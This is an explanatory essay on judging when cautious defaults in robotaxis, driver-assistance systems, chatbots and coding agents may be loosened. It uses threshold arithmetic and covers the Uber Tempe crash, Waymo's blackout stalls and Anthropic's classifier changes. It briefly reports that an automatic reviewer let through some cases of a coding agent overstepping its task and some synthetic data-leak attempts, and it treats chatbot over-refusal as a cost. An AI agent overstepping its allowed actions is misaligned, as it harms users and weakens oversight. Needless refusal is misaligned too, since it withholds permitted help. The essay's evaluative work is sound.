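# How commercial pressure loosens cautious defaults in deployed autonomous systems, and how to judge whether a loosening is justified

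## What a cautious default is, and two ways to loosen one

A cautious default is a setting or rule that makes an automated system stop, yield, refuse or ask when it is unsure, even though this makes the system less useful. Makers of robotaxis, driver-assistance systems, chatbots and software agents (programs that do computer work for a user) often release their products with such settings and relax them later, to please users or to grow. A loosening is any change that makes the system act where it previously held back, whether or not the change is justified. Some loosenings make a product more useful and leave everyone as safe as before. Others shift risk onto people who never agreed to it, and users often cannot tell which has happened.

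Engineers generally program self-driving cars to stop when the software is unsure (Fortune, 2025). Robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request a confirmation check before going through. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it set up these checks in its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, the requests piled up, and Waymo then began to loosen the rule.

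For a chatbot, the equivalent is a refusal or something close to one. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all questions about biology because the model could have given real help to someone building a biological weapon. A classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) passed those questions to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had expected this to frustrate people with legitimate questions.

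Software agents usually ask for approval before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative". It also prevented users from leaving the agent to do a long task unattended.

### What a firm can change

A firm can loosen a default by raising its threshold, which is the estimated probability of a hazard at which the system switches to its cautious response. The system still checks for hazards, but the car brakes or the chatbot refuses only on stronger evidence, and therefore less often.

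A firm can also remove a safeguard outright. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission prompt, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations. Uber likewise disabled emergency braking in its self-driving test cars.

A firm can also leave the check alone and widen the conditions in which the system may operate, for example to a new city, worse weather or a different kind of user. Widening is easy to overlook because it may not require changing any setting inside the system. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that Anthropic used its test findings to strengthen auto mode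 across all its products, but that the published data are specifically for Claude Code, so it is unclear how far the evidence applies to people doing other work in other apps.

Real changes often combine the two. Auto mode replaced a human check with an automatic one that has its own threshold, so anyone judging that change has at least two things to examine: the removal of the human check and the new threshold.

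### When caution is worth its cost

A cautious system can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a cautious response when there is no hazard, such as braking for a plastic bag. In a chatbot, the usual false alarm is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. A miss is a failure to respond cautiously to a real hazard.

How likely must a hazard be before the system should hold back? Call its probability p, the cost of a false alarm Cf and the cost of a miss Cm. Assume for the moment that caution fully averts a real hazard at no cost worth counting, and that carrying on is free when there is no hazard. A cautious response then costs Cf whenever the situation turns out to be harmless, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cf. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × Cm. Caution is the cheaper choice when

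p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cf

and, after collecting the terms in p, when

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm).

Doctors have long used the same comparison. *The threshold model revisited* credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value.

Caution often averts only part of the harm, and the formula can account for this. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It sets the harm of needless surgery at 5 and the harm of a missed cancer at 95, based on rates of death and severe illness. A cancer found in time still causes a harm of 15, so finding it prevents 80. The threshold for intervening is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6 percent. When a car's braking can only soften a collision, Cm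 likewise becomes the harm that braking would have prevented, which raises the threshold somewhat.

If a miss by a robotaxi is 9,999 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9,999), or 0.0001, and the car should stop for anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a real hazard. The threshold is this low because a miss could kill a pedestrian, while a needless stop might delay a passenger by only a few seconds.

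Suppose next that the harm of a miss falls entirely on people who neither own nor ride in the car, and that the firm counts only a tenth of it. In the firm's calculation, a miss then counts as much as about 1,000 needless stops, and the threshold is about 0.001, ten times higher than before. If an object has a probability of 0.0005 of being a person, the expected harm of driving on equals about five needless stops when all the harm counts, but only half of one when a tenth of it does. So the firm's car drives on and a car that counts the full harm stops, even if both have the same sensors, the same estimate and no mistakes in their arithmetic. Wynants and colleagues make the corresponding point about health care, where the best threshold for society has to rest on costs to society and not only on costs to the provider.

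The formula also works in reverse, so an outsider who knows only the threshold can calculate how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false alarm. A threshold of 5 percent implies that a miss is 19 times as bad, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out for medical treatment. A threshold of 0.001 implies a ratio of 999. Anyone who thinks that ratio is too low for the hazard can object to the setting before any data on crashes or complaints come in.

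All of this assumes that the probabilities are about right. If objects that the software scores at 0.00005 turn out to be people one time in 2,000 (0.0005), the car will still drive past them, even with a perfectly chosen threshold of 0.0001.

### Fewer false alarms, by two routes

Errors occur because harmless and dangerous situations produce overlapping evidence. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, illustrate this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their made-up population, readings between 10 and 40 occur in both healthy and diseased eyes. A cutoff at 20 catches 90 percent of the diseased eyes and wrongly flags half of the healthy ones. A higher cutoff flags fewer healthy eyes but misses more glaucoma. No cutoff eliminates both errors, because the readings overlap. A system's discrimination is how well it tells real hazards from harmless situations,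 whatever its threshold.

Moving a threshold on a fixed detector therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other. This happened when the ovarian tumour model was applied to the same patients at two thresholds. At 6 percent, the model wrongly flagged 39 percent of the benign tumours and missed 2 percent of the cancers. At 50 percent, it wrongly flagged only 10 percent of the benign tumours but missed 24 percent of the cancers.

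This matters when a firm loosens a default. In an invented example on the scale of a robotaxi fleet, the cars make a million ambiguous detections, of which ten are real hazards. The old setting produces about 10,000 false alarms and catches nine of the ten hazards. The firm can raise the threshold or build a better detector. The table weighs errors in units of one false alarm, counting a miss first as 9,999 units and then as a tenth of that.

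| | False alarms | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | Total cost, all harm counted | Total cost, a tenth of the harm of misses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old setting | 10,000 | 9 | 1 | about 20,000 | about 11,000 |
| Raised threshold | 1,000 | 7 | 3 | about 31,000 | about 4,000 |
| Better detector | 1,000 | 9 | 1 | about 11,000 | about 2,000 |

Both changes remove nine out of ten needless stops, so users notice the same improvement, but only the better detector keeps the protection. The raised threshold triples the misses, from one in a million detections to three, and hardly any passenger will ever witness one. When all the harm is counted, raising the threshold increases the total cost by about half. A firm that counts only a tenth of the harm from misses would see its total cost fall by almost two thirds, so it could adopt the change in good faith and report a success.

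The disagreement is over how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Raising the threshold prevents 9,000 false alarms but adds two misses, so anyone defending the change has to argue that a miss is less than 4,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

The complaint about the old setting had some merit, though. Only nine of roughly 10,000 stops had a real hazard behind them, so a passenger who called every stop a mistake would almost always have been right. When hazards are rare, most alarms will be false unless the detector is superb. Swets and colleagues mention cracks in aircraft wings, which are dangerous enough to favor flagging the slightest sign, but so rare that doing so would produce an unworkable number of false positives. False alarms can also undermine the protection. In *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley name them as a common reason why people neglect automated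 aids, and trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the hazard was. Adding false alarms and misses together doesn't help in judging a setting either. A car that never stopped for anything would make only ten errors in the million detections, against about 10,000 for the old setting, but it would hit every real hazard.

### Telling the routes apart

To tell whether a firm moved the threshold or improved the detector, an outsider needs the misses as well as the false alarms, and sometimes more. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, compare two readings of mammograms. One catches 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 20 percent of healthy women; the other catches 95 percent and wrongly flags 50 percent. These results could come from one detector at two thresholds or from two detectors of different quality. The ROC curve settles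 the question by plotting the share of hazards caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, at every threshold. Moving the threshold moves the result along the curve, while better discrimination raises the curve. Even without a plot, if false alarms fall and the share of hazards caught does not, on comparable cases, a change in threshold alone cannot explain the result.

Anthropic's own tests of auto mode show a trade-off like the one in the ovarian model. According to a summary by the technology blog gu-log (2026), the first-stage check wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions, while the full system wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent. But the full system also let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, up from 6.6 percent with the first stage alone. The 17 percent figure is rough because there were so few cases, but the share let through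 also rose, from 1.8 to 5.7 percent, in a test on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

Whether the exchange was a good one depends on how often the agent oversteps, which these percentages don't show. If one action in 10,000 oversteps, the full system avoids about 7,800 false alarms for each additional miss. If one in 1,000 does, it avoids about 780. A false alarm also does fairly little harm here, since the agent usually finds another way or asks the user after a block, and a low Cf favors a low threshold.

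Better detectors exist, and they generally come from better evidence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a redesign of the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons. The earlier version checked questions and answers separately. The new one checks each answer together with its question and also uses signals from inside the model. It refused far fewer harmless requests and held up better against people who tried to break it, so the result is at least as good as the table's third row.

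Most announcements are harder to classify. The August 2026 update to Fable 5 cut the diversions of biology questions by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic says it moved the boundary and also made the classifier better at telling benign questions from risky ones, through new rules, expert comments and retraining. A real gain in discrimination is therefore plausible. But Anthropic says only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and gives no miss rate for either version. The 85 percent reduction is consistent with both the second and third rows of the table.

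Waymo's change after the power cut is similar. Information about a regional outage gives a car a good explanation for a dark traffic light, and it fully counts as new evidence. Waymo published no error rates with the change.

### Recalibration and erosion

A recalibration is a loosening backed by evidence that total harm, including harm to outsiders, does not rise. The better detector in the table qualifies if somebody has measured its catches as well as its false alarms. An erosion is a loosening that raises risk without such evidence, usually in small steps that each look harmless. For example, ten successive increases of 26 percent multiply a threshold by about ten. A loosening that has no evidence behind it but turns out to do no damage fits neither definition, and nobody should call it a recalibration until the evidence exists.

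A threshold may move even when the detector hasn't improved, because the right threshold depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome, and these can change. Swets and colleagues describe how laboratories took HIV tests whose thresholds had been right for screening donated blood and used them unchanged to diagnose people. Discarding a pint of clean blood does little harm, but alarming a healthy person does more, so diagnosis called for a stricter standard of evidence. Later, better treatments raised the value of finding an infection, and they argued that doctors should test far more readily.

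A firm may also discover that it had the costs wrong from the start, perhaps because it assumed that a stopped car is always safe. If a miss in the robotaxi example were really as bad as 2,000 false alarms and not 9,999, the old setting would cost about 12,000 units and the raised threshold about 7,000, and the firm would be right to raise it even if the detector had not improved. Such corrections are legitimate but easy to abuse, because the people who revise the estimate often want the looser setting. Even disinterested experts disagree about such costs. Wynants and colleagues recount that American heart associations lowered the accepted threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease in 2013, and that a government task force later raised it. A firm that revises a cost should therefore have separate evidence for the change and be able to say what it learned and when.

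Someone who has to make, approve or judge a loosening can take the questions in this order:

1. What did the old setting protect against, and whom?
2. What does the caution cost, including any danger that it creates?
3. Where does the pressure to loosen come from, and who bears the added risk?
4. Did the system's discrimination improve, or did only the threshold move, as critics may ask of Waymo's more assertive driving?
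5. Has there been enough use to show that the looser setting is safe?
6. Does the remaining safeguard, the protection that everyone still relies on after the change, work in practice?
7. Can the firm's measure of success register the harm, for example when a chatbot's rules on self-harm change?
8. Who approves the change, how does the firm release it, and what is the reversal trigger, the result fixed in advance that obliges the firm to restore the earlier setting?
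9. On all the evidence, is this a recalibration or an erosion?

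## What the setting protected against: Uber's disabled emergency braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Two systems could brake hard for a person in the road, but Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in system and restricted its own. It had also stopped putting a second employee in the car. Uber had a defensible reason for each decision, but together they left one employee, who was streaming a television show on a phone, as the only protection against a software mistake.

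*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It corrects the NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which shaped the early news coverage. The preliminary report put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for hard braking at 1.3 seconds; the final figures are 5.6 and 1.2. It also repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, and described a system that did not alert the operator. According to the final report, the software delayed hard braking for a second and then allowed it only in some cases, and it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

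### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was following a mapped test route at about 44 mph. Its operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that type of object and from its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history.

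| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
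| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the car plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel |

A few successive positions would have shown that Herzberg was crossing the road, but the software kept discarding them. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to assign the goal of crossing to people away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only while the classification held steady. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Its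 cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing between junctions.

Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software failed to identify the danger, so a more cautious threshold would have made little difference. Once the software detected the danger, the car's response depended on settings that Uber had chosen.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) of more than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). In an emergency, the software withheld its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this action suppression. The operator got no alert when the second began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB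 Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* is a useful summary but wrongly places an alert at the start of the second.

After that second, the software calculated whether braking within those two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked up to the limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

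That rule looks odd next to the threshold formula, Cf / (Cf + Cm), where Cm is the harm prevented by softening the crash. Uber's rule in effect set Cm to zero, which makes the threshold 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the car would never brake hard for someone it could not avoid hitting, even if the software put the probability that she was there at 1.

The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin reacting in time to prevent the crash.

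### What braking could still have done

The effect of braking at 1.2 seconds can be estimated from the recorded speeds. If a car brakes from speed v0 at a steady deceleration a, its speed v after a distance d satisfies

v² = v0² − 2ad.

The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and the speeds over the last 1.2 seconds put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. With full braking at Uber's cap of 7 m/s²,

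v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60,

so v is about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph. The car actually hit Herzberg at 39 mph, with about five times as much kinetic energy.

The car could brake harder than the cap allowed. Tempe police determined that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At that rate, it would have stopped in 20.6 metres, just short of her. But brakes don't reach full force instantly, and with a delay of a fifth of a second, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph.

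Uber's limit on jerk made a larger difference. With braking building at 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2. Even without the one-second delay, and if allowed to brake just to soften the crash, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Under the same conditions, the later limit of 20 m/s³ would have cut the impact speed to about 22 or 23 mph. Removing the delay would have recovered only part of the lost braking, so anyone reviewing the setting needed to look at the jerk limit too. Once the second had passed, even instant braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph.

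A slower car also arrives later. In the 17 mph case it would have reached the point of impact about 0.4 seconds later, giving Herzberg, who was still walking, more time to get out of its path. Volvo simulated how its own factory system, City Safety, would have performed, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 variations the car missed her, because she had time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

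Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked ideally. City Safety could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, so the crash was at the edge of its range. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, which seems a fair reading of both tests.

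### Three protections and the reasons for weakening them

Early coverage confused two of Uber's decisions. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking to reduce erratic behaviour, but Uber had given that reason for restricting its own software. Volvo's factory system, City Safety, was off because Volvo and Uber both considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritise between their commands if both tried to brake, which could itself be a hazard. But after switching off City Safety, which would brake to soften a collision, Uber did not make its own software do the same.

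According to the NTSB, Uber restricted its cars' hard braking because it worried that false alarms would lead to extreme manoeuvres. At 45 mph in traffic, a needless emergency stop can cause a crash from behind, so a false alarm is far more serious than the few seconds' delay assumed in the earlier robotaxi example. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. These 25 cases show that the traffic behind was a real danger, but the NTSB doesn't say whether false braking caused any of them.

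The software was also immature, so false alarms were likely. Engineers told Business Insider that cars sometimes stopped for the shadows of tree branches, though Uber denied this and said they stopped only for actual branches. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but it objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash had become unavoidable.

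The second employee had sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, checking the car's path and noting anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had installed a tablet that made notes easier to enter, and it told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. Uber's reasoning made sense for the note-taking, but the second person could also spot hazards, and their presence reminded the driver to watch the road. Without a second person, the driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, were using two operators.

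Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed Uber's leadership to ask for the second person back. According to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), Miller also complained that safety drivers behaved poorly and that some seemed badly trained or vetted.

When Uber began relying mainly on drivers to respond to emergencies, it already had direct evidence that some used their phones at the wheel, as the driver in the Tempe crash later did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against phones, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. It caught that many even though managers infrequently checked video from the driver-facing cameras, usually after someone had reported a possible violation.

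How much risk removing a protection adds depends on how many others are left. Suppose four protections each fail independently in one hazard out of ten. All four then fail together in 1 hazard out of 10,000. Removing one protection raises that to 10 in 10,000, removing a second raises it to 100, and removing a third raises it to 1,000. The first removal adds nine failures per 10,000 hazards, while the third adds 900. A good record after the first removal is therefore weak evidence that the third is acceptable. Uber's protections were also not independent, because when the system suppressed hard braking, it relied on the operator to act.

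Nobody at Uber seems to have had the job of keeping track of the whole set of safeguards. The self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no safety manager responsible solely for assessing the risk of its road tests. Its head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the unit did have a technical team for system safety, but one engineer told Business Insider that a team might not know that another had disabled a feature. If so, a team could weigh its own change carefully and still be wrong about what else would protect a pedestrian.

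### How strong is the evidence of commercial pressure?

The claim that Uber gave up braking for a smoother ride rests mainly on an investigation by Business Insider, which interviewed seven unnamed current and former employees and reviewed internal emails and other documents. In November 2017 a member of the product team sent out a document that asked engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics" and allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a large demonstration planned for the end of the year. Leaders were separately preparing a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, for about April 2018, and several employees believed that the wish to impress him was the reason for the general push for smoothness.

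Two days after that document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to make emergency manoeuvres by itself. This looks like the decision the NTSB calls action suppression, though the agency gives no date for it. The engineers said they were doing it for safety, because sudden braking or swerving could be dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and nearby drivers were not paying attention. An employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, but this is an inference about motive. If the dates are right, the engineers gave the operator more responsibility only weeks after Uber removed the second operator.

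Other reporting supports this general account but adds little proof. Streetsblog (2018) relayed a report by The Information in which two anonymous sources said that Uber had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also relayed a report that Uber had an internal goal of carrying paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. However, Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so no customer's comfort was at stake in Tempe that night. The NTSB gives false alarms as Uber's reason for the suppression and does not mention the demonstration.

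The commercial motive is much clearer for removing the second operator, because Uber said that the change let it run more vehicles. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that it doubled the miles for each pair of drivers. Khosrowshahi later told employees that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, but that admission does not establish why the brakes were restricted. The emails show that Uber wanted smoother rides when it limited hard braking, but not that this was the reason for the limit. A reviewer does not need to settle the question, because the change removed the same protection whether the engineers made it for passengers' comfort or for the safety of the car behind.

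### Cause and blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against their complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

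Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, reached a similar ranking in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, on the blog 4brad. Templeton argued that every prototype makes dangerous mistakes, so the primary fault lay with a poor safety driver and a poor protocol for safety drivers, and the software came second. This explains the crash persuasively, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented it, though Uber was responsible for the protocol as well as the software. The argument is less useful to someone approving a setting, who cannot choose which operator will be in the car when the software fails.

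Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Streetsblog (2019) reported. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state eight days after the crash.

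### Listing what else covers the hazard

Before changing a cautious setting, someone should write down the specific hazard it covers, and then everything else that covers the same hazard. "Emergency braking prevents collisions" would not have helped Uber much, because the operator also prevents collisions, which makes the setting look redundant. "A person crosses where the software does not expect it, and the software notices too late for gentle braking" is more useful because it raises the question of who or what would stop the car. Uber's protections against that hazard changed a great deal between the crash and December 2018, when it resumed testing on public roads.

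| Protection | On the night of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will cross | Only from steady tracking as a pedestrian | Crossing midblock is a possible goal; history survives reclassification |
| Uber's own hard braking | Suppressed for one second; never used only to soften a crash | No suppression; used to soften a crash as well |
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off | On |
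| Driver | One operator, with infrequent video checks | One operator, with a camera that detects inattention and sounds an alert |
| Second employee | None | In the passenger seat |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |

The right-hand column also shows that the original reasons for disabling City Safety were solvable problems. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes. Within nine months of the crash, the incompatibility that had justified switching off City Safety was gone. An engineer who disables a protection for a technical reason can record what would allow it to be turned back on and who is working on that.

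Uber gradually shortened the action suppression delay, testing the effect, before removing the delay entirely. It reported no increase in false hard braking. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the engineers' original worry was mistaken, because the cars were now driving at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also notes that Uber had made other technical changes at the same time. Better tracking may have prevented false alarms that the old software would have raised at 45 mph.

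Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that the company had fixed the failure it knew about, but it is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other people in other places, because the engineers had already studied this crash.

The lower speed is easier to credit with improving safety, because it helps even when the car recognises a hazard late. At 25 mph, a hazard 1.2 seconds ahead is about 13 metres away. A car whose braking builds to 7 m/s² at the new limit of 20 m/s³ stops in about 11 metres. Driving slowly also reduces the harm from a missed hazard and makes a needless stop less dangerous for the car behind.

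Uber could have had much of this protection before the crash, without needless emergency stops at 45 mph, by testing more slowly while the software was immature or by keeping the second operator until City Safety was working again. It would have driven fewer test miles as a result.

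## What caution costs: stalled robotaxis, false braking and needless refusals

Uber's engineers limited their car's automatic braking to avoid a real danger, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Cautious settings can also cause harm when a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance or a chatbot withholds medical information that someone needs. These harms are valid reasons to consider loosening a setting, no matter who raises them. A slow ride or a poor rating mainly hurts the firm and is not a safety argument, although a single needless stop can cause both kinds of harm.

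### Stopped cars and fire engines

Driverless cars can stop in the street when their software is uncertain. In August 2023, officials knew of almost 600 unexpected stops since driverless service began in San Francisco, and thought the true number was probably much higher, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The two operators, Waymo and General Motors' Cruise, did not disclose their own counts.

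San Francisco firefighters had filed at least 39 reports of robotaxis getting in their way in 2023 when Firehouse published *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, and Mission Local (2023) counted about 55 by August. In a March report, the San Francisco Fire Department (2023) said a ladder truck returning from a call met two Cruise cars blocking Geary Street. Robotaxis also blocked firehouse driveways twice, so another station had to send an ambulance to a medical emergency. In April a firefighter added "Number 3 today!" to a report, according to notes published by Mission Local (2023).

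Only some of these reports support a looser setting. Firehouse describes a robotaxi that drove through emergency tape into a street strewn with storm-damaged electrical wires, then continued past emergency vehicles, with wires tangled around its roof sensors. That car needed more caution. If a firm responded to all 55 reports by making its cars less likely to stop, it might clear some driveways but also send more cars into fire scenes. Anyone using the total as an argument first has to separate the cases of too much caution from the cases of too little.

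The problem has outlasted those early fleets. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Texas had already responded to similar incidents with rules on licensing and emergency plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). A San Francisco supervisor wants to fine the companies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*). A firm that wants its cars to stop less often in the wrong places may therefore be responding to the public as well as to its customers.

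### The December 2025 blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

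Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day, but so many requested confirmation checks at once that staff responded late. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. This may have made it harder for the cars to reach staff.

Asking remote staff for help is a precaution that normally causes little delay, but it can leave cars stuck during a blackout. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so hardly any car waits. If a blackout raises the number to 100, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also noted that some robotaxis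 were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

The harm done by a false alarm therefore depends on the circumstances. In the earlier robotaxi example, a miss was 9,999 times as bad as a needless stop, and the threshold was 0.0001. If a needless stop during a blackout does 100 times the usual harm because it blocks a junction, the threshold becomes 100 / (100 + 9,999), or about 0.01. A car should then proceed in many situations where it would have been right to wait the day before. It still has to estimate the hazard correctly, and people on foot are harder to see when the street lights are out.

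This is a strong argument for changing the rule, but not necessarily for having cars cross more readily. Waymo could also make waiting less harmful. During the outage it eventually told its cars to pull over and park at the kerb, where they block far less traffic than in a lane. More remote staff would have shortened the queue. At a hearing the following March, Waymo representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when the company would add capacity. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from an overcautious rule and how much from too few staff to answer requests.

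Axios raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis stalling in an earthquake, flood or fire. A default that stops the car whenever it loses contact with staff would be most likely to fail in those conditions.

### Braking for nothing

Phantom braking is drivers' term for a car braking for a hazard that isn't there. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, many about sudden braking at highway speed. By May it had 758 complaints, or about one for every 550 cars. That ratio is a poor measure of how often the cars braked for nothing, because most drivers never write to a regulator and news of the investigation probably encouraged some to complain.

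Robotaxis have had the same problem. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise over cars that braked hard or became immobile, after reports that other vehicles had rear-ended braking Cruise cars. It closed the case in 2024, when Cruise issued a software recall, in which a company formally reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually fixes it with an update.

To estimate how far this should move the threshold, suppose one needless hard stop in 100 on a fast road causes a rear-end crash, and that such a crash is a tenth as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Each needless stop then does, on average, about a thousandth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian, so the threshold is about 0.001. The firm in the earlier example reached that figure only by ignoring nine tenths of the harm to outsiders, but here it comes from counting all the harm, including harm to the people in the car behind, who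 are outsiders too.

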